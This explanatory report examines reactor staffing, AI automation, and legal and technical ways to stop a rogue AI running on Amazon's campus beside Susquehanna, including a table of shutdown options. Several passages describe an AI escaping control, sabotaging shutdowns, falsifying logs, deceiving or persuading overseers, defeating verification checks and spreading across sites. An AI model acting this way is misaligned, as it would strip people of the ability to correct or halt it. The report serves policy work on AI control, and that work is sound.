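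The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI describes four levels of AI autonomy. At the lowest level, AI provides information to a person who makes the decision. At the second, it recommends actions. At the third, it makes decisions under human supervision, and at the fourth, it makes them without human intervention. The document search and maintenance tools belong to the two lower levels. No AI system is known to manipulate the controls of a US power reactor.

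### The case for fewer people

Cost is the most practical argument for smaller crews. Crane needs at least 13 people to fill its licensed posts over the long run. If each costs Constellation $250,000 a year and the plant runs at full power 90 percent of the time, producing about 6.6 million megawatt-hours a year, those 13 people would add about 50 cents to the cost of each megawatt-hour. At a 5-megawatt reactor, the same crew would add about $82, more than many customers pay for the electricity. Having only one post, filled by four people, would reduce that to about $25, or to about $2.50 if the same four people monitored ten such reactors.

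Removing licensed operators from a large plant would save very little compared with the value of the power, but at a microreactor it could determine whether anyone builds the plant. A 300-megawatt campus would need 60 reactors of 5 megawatts each, and staffing them would take 240 people if every reactor had its own post.

Supporters of automation can also point to accidents that people caused, or made worse, as operators did at Three Mile Island. In 1961, three men died at SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho, after one of them pulled the central control rod too far out by hand. The core's power surged within a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to correct the mistake. A reactor that cools itself and cannot surge like that would be safer than one that depends on its crew making no mistakes.

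But people can also deal with accidents that designers did not expect. After the 2011 tsunami, workers at Fukushima Daini, a few miles south of Fukushima Daiichi, laid about nine kilometers of temporary power cable, most of it by hand, to restore cooling. All four reactors avoided a meltdown. A self-reliant plant should not need such a rescue if its designers planned for the right accidents. If they did not, a distant operator could begin a shutdown but could not do physical work at the plant, such as laying cable.

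Automation can also make the remaining operators less capable. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that people who mostly watch an automatic system lose practice at the tasks they must take over when it fails. Simulator training helps, but someone monitoring ten reactors may be slow to notice that one is operating abnormally, or may trust the software's explanation.

The two newest reactors at Vogtle can cool themselves for 72 hours after an accident without operator action or alternating current, but individually licensed operators still run them. Those crews add very little to the price of electricity from a plant that size. A microreactor would keep the same human presence only if its owner paid much more for it per unit of electricity, or if the NRC required it for reasons other than the reactor's own safety.

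## Could these powers be used to stop an AI system?

At today's plants, shutting down the reactor is a poor way to stop a dangerous AI system, because a data center connected to the grid keeps running. At Amazon's campus beside Susquehanna, Amazon's staff could turn off the computers within minutes. If they refused, officials would need help from a court and the local utility more than from the NRC.

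*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. The paper puts cutting the power last in a sequence of six responses because it is the least precise and most costly. The first five are detection, voluntary disconnection from the network, shutdown of the model by its developer, shutdown of the building by its operator, and forced disconnection from the internet. The paper suggests that officials would most want a power cut against a moderately dangerous system on hardware they can identify, and that in a much worse emergency they might disregard the legal obstacles.

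The three cases below are inferences from Susquehanna's rules, contracts and wiring, not from a study of nuclear plants in this role. Suppose federal officials believe they must stop an AI system on a fully built Amazon campus. The campus draws 1,920 megawatts, all through the grid, and the system uses 20 of them. Amazon runs the buildings, though another company may have developed the system.

### If the company cooperates

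The officials can ask Amazon to stop the system, but Amazon decides. It needs no court order because it controls its own buildings. Its engineers would probably start by stopping the software and cutting its network connections, which takes minutes if they know which machines it is using. If the software no longer responded to their commands, technicians could open the breakers that feed those machines and switch off the backup batteries. Other work on the same circuits would stop too, but nobody outside the campus would lose power.

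Another reason to stop the software first is that a sudden power cut erases the chips' working memory, which investigators may need. Saved copies of the system would survive a power cut, so Amazon would also have to make sure nobody restarted the system from one.

If Amazon had to turn off the whole campus, it should do so in stages. Dropping 1,920 megawatts at once would disturb the grid more than the data center disconnections in Northern Virginia did in 2024. The reactors could keep running throughout, and Talen would sell the electricity to someone else.

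On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so the order in effect shut the models off worldwide (*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). The order was fast but imprecise, and it did not cover the computers running the models.

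### If the company refuses

Colgan and colleagues think that if Amazon disagreed with the officials and left the system on, the realistic option would be to go to court. The Justice Department could ask a federal judge to order a shutdown or, if the system was breaking into other organizations' computers, seek a warrant to seize the servers. A judge can act within hours in an emergency, but needs evidence and a legal basis, and Amazon could appeal. Marshals or FBI agents would then go to the campus, not the reactors.

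A judge might also order PPL, the utility, to cut the campus's grid feed. In 1977, the Supreme Court let a judge order a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed. Cutting off a large customer's power would go much further, so PPL might contest the order. Once PPL agreed, its control room could open the breakers in seconds.

The Energy Department's emergency powers, which look quicker, serve to free up electricity for other customers while the data centers' computers keep running. In July 2026 the department told East Coast data centers to use their backup generators during a heatwave (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An order in October let a power distributor direct large customers to do the same (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*).

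An order meant to stop an AI system would be a new use of those powers, and courts have become less willing to accept new uses. In September 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open, finding that the department had read "emergency" too broadly (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). The department issued a seventh order for the same plant in November (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). A determined president might therefore try to stop an AI system with an emergency order, and PPL might obey it until a court overturned it.

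Even then, Amazon would have its generators. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. A company that wanted to keep one system running could save fuel by turning off everything else. If the campus had enough diesel to run its full 1,920-megawatt load for one day, the same fuel would run a 20-megawatt system for 96 days. To shut that system down, officials would have to stop the fuel trucks and wait for the diesel to run out, or enter the buildings.

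Congress and the UK Parliament have considered giving officials more direct powers:

- Lieu (2026), in *AI Kill Switch Act*, proposes letting the secretary of homeland security order a company to shut down an AI system after certain incidents, such as the system sabotaging an earlier shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Fines for disobeying could reach $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year.
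- In Britain, Sobel, in *Alex Sobel's amendment*, proposed regulations that could let a minister direct the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems in them, in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the test as a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security.

Both proposals target the computers rather than their electricity supply. The US bill would still rely on the company to carry out the order, with fines and lawsuits if it didn't. By default, the bill would cover only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. That could leave out firms like the one in Colgan and colleagues' main example, a mid-sized company that modifies a licensed model and runs it in rented space. The model's original developer might be covered but have no control over the modified system.

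Going to the NRC instead would waste days and leave the campus running.

### If nobody knows whom to believe

Suppose a caller who claims to be from the Department of Homeland Security tells Amazon's site manager to shut down the AI system. The monitoring software shows nothing unusual, and the manager reads in an email from an Amazon executive that the call is a hoax. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable AI system could cause this kind of confusion by falsifying its logs, deceiving the people who might stop it, or breaking into the computers that carry the shutdown order.

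RAND, a US research organization, ran four exercises in 2025 in which officials and analysts played the president's senior advisers. The scenario was a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the players favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. But they agreed that a few steps made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centers that might be compromised.

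Amazon's site manager could do much the same by cutting the system's outside connections and pausing its work with the power still on. The manager could do this within minutes, on the company's own authority, and reverse it if the call was a hoax. It would interrupt some customer services but nobody's electricity. Meanwhile, the staff could call the department back on a number they already had and ask it to send someone in person.

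One check may not be enough. Suppose only one such call in 100 is genuine, and a check passes 95 percent of genuine calls and 2 percent of hoaxes. Out of 10,000 calls, 95 genuine ones and 198 hoaxes would pass, so about two-thirds of the calls that passed would be hoaxes. A call that also passed a second check of the same quality would have about a 96 percent chance of being genuine. The second check helps this much only if it is independent of the first, and an AI system that controlled both the company's email and its phones might defeat both checks at once.

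Even a manager who believed the caller might not know whether the danger justified a shutdown. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Amazon and the government could agree in advance on who may ask for a shutdown, how staff should verify the request, and what they should turn off first.

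Tripping Susquehanna's reactors on the strength of such a call would be much harder to reverse than pausing software.

### Choosing what to switch off

An emergency shutdown can affect anything from a single chip to a whole data center. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) advises officials to look for the least disruptive method that will end the incident. The table applies that advice to the 20-megawatt system on Amazon's grid-connected campus.

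| Method | Time once someone has decided | What it stops | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon stops the software and its network connections | Minutes | The AI system, if Amazon knows where it is running | Small |
| Amazon opens breakers inside the campus and disables the backup | Minutes | The AI system and other machines on the same circuits | Some customers lose service |
| PPL opens the campus's grid feed | Seconds | Up to 1,920 MW of computers, except any that have backup power | Many customers lose service; the grid gets a jolt |
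| Operators trip both reactors | Seconds | No computers | PJM loses 2,494 MW |
| The NRC orders both reactors to shut down | Days | No computers | PJM loses 2,494 MW, perhaps for months |

Cutting the grid feed would disconnect 96 times as much load as the AI system uses. Tripping the reactors would remove about 125 times as much power as the AI system uses, but the system would keep running. On a very cold night, PJM might then have to cut off power to some homes.

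Even if a campus had only a direct line to the plant, Talen could cut off the campus by opening the breakers on that line. The reactors would keep running for everyone else, and the plant would keep its offsite power. At an existing plant, tripping the reactors makes sense mainly when the AI system threatens them.

### A system spread over several sites

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls it "relatively technically straightforward" to shut down AI systems that are contained in data centers. Stopping a system gets harder with each additional site it runs on. If officials have a 90 percent chance of stopping it at any one site within an hour, and the attempts are independent, their chance of stopping it everywhere within that hour is 53 percent for six sites (0.9⁶) and 12 percent for 20.

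A finished AI model could easily have many places to run. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so more sites can do it, and those sites are smaller and harder to spot. They also warn that cutting the power is unlikely to work if the system can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can find it and issue an order. Training is easier to disrupt, because when several campuses work closely together on one training run, losing one may stall or slow the whole run.

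Nuclear contracts would not help officials find the data centers running an AI system, because the electricity could be used anywhere on the grid. Shutting down every US reactor would probably hurt households more than data centers, since most data centers, unlike most homes, have backup generators.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) looked at three ways to fight an AI system that had spread around the world: damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and sending other AI programs to attack it. Vermeer found none of them likely to be reliable, and the explosions and the internet shutdown would do enormous damage to society. The study deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centers, though Vermeer expected them to be an important part of any overall strategy. Vermeer also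 recommended that governments plan and coordinate before a crisis.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) sets a more modest goal for the early response, which is to stop the AI system from operating freely, even if copies survive. It proposes doing this by targeting the infrastructure the system needs, including power generation and distribution. But people need the same infrastructure, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that an AI system built into power grids, communications and finance might be impossible to shut off without severe harm to society. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that switching off the original system may also come too late if people and other programs have already acted on its output.

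### Do required staff keep people in control?

Reactor operators might still limit what an AI system or its owners can do, even if nobody plans to use them to shut the system down. The law requires human operators however good the software gets, so anyone who wants the plant's electricity needs enough of them to keep coming to work. If they refuse, the owner has to persuade them or train replacements, which is slow. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about economies and states, so extending it to reactor crews is an inference.

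People whom others depend on have sometimes changed history by refusing to cooperate. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building for the leaders of a coup, and the coup collapsed within days.

The argument works best for a slow conflict. If a company kept a dangerous project going for months against the wishes of most of the public, it would need the continuing cooperation of operators, guards and refueling crews, and any of these groups could interfere. In an emergency lasting a few hours, a dispute like that would not have time to affect the outcome.

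The main obstacle to stopping an AI system this way is the grid. Susquehanna's operators can withhold the plant's electricity, but Amazon's campus can use power from other plants. To cut off the campus, workers at many of those plants, or the people who run PPL's lines, would also have to refuse to supply it. Required staff would have much more control over a data center that depended on its own reactors, but the new designs best suited to that arrangement may also need the fewest staff.

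Skeptics can also point out that most operators nearly always do what their procedures and employers tell them, and that the plant could run without the few who refused. This protects the plant from a few people with strange ideas, but also means that a refusal would work only if the danger was obvious to most of the staff. They would have to learn about the danger from the news, officials or Amazon's employees.

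A shutdown would also cost Talen and Amazon money. At $50 per megawatt-hour, Susquehanna's two units earn about $3 million a day, and PJM may badly need their output in winter. The lost revenue would give Talen reason to listen to its operators, but also to replace them. Amazon could lose even more. If each AI chip and its cooling used 2 kilowatts and the chip rented for $3 an hour, a full campus would hold 960,000 chips and bring in about $2.9 million an hour, nearly as much as the reactors earn in a day. Amazon could easily afford to help Talen pay for replacement staff.

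Any power to stop a plant can be misused. An attacker might forge a shutdown order to cause a blackout, or honest officials might misread the evidence. Human staff provide some protection because they can question an order and call someone to check it, while an automatic switch would respond to anyone with the right password. But checking takes time, and the delay could be serious if the order was genuine.

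The AI system itself might also influence the people who hold these powers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had been paid to research the policy issues in advance. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 percentage points relative to a control group, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

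An AI system trying to keep the electricity flowing would only need operators to keep doing their normal work. It wouldn't have to persuade them to break rules, which is harder than changing someone's opinion in a written conversation, or reach them in the control room, where a plant can ban AI chatbots. People trying to stop the system would have to persuade dozens of operators to risk their jobs, and the system could focus on persuading Talen's executives or government officials, who can bring in replacements. Talen could require staff to confirm unusual requests in person with someone they know. This would make impersonation harder, but it would not stop an AI system from persuading that person first.
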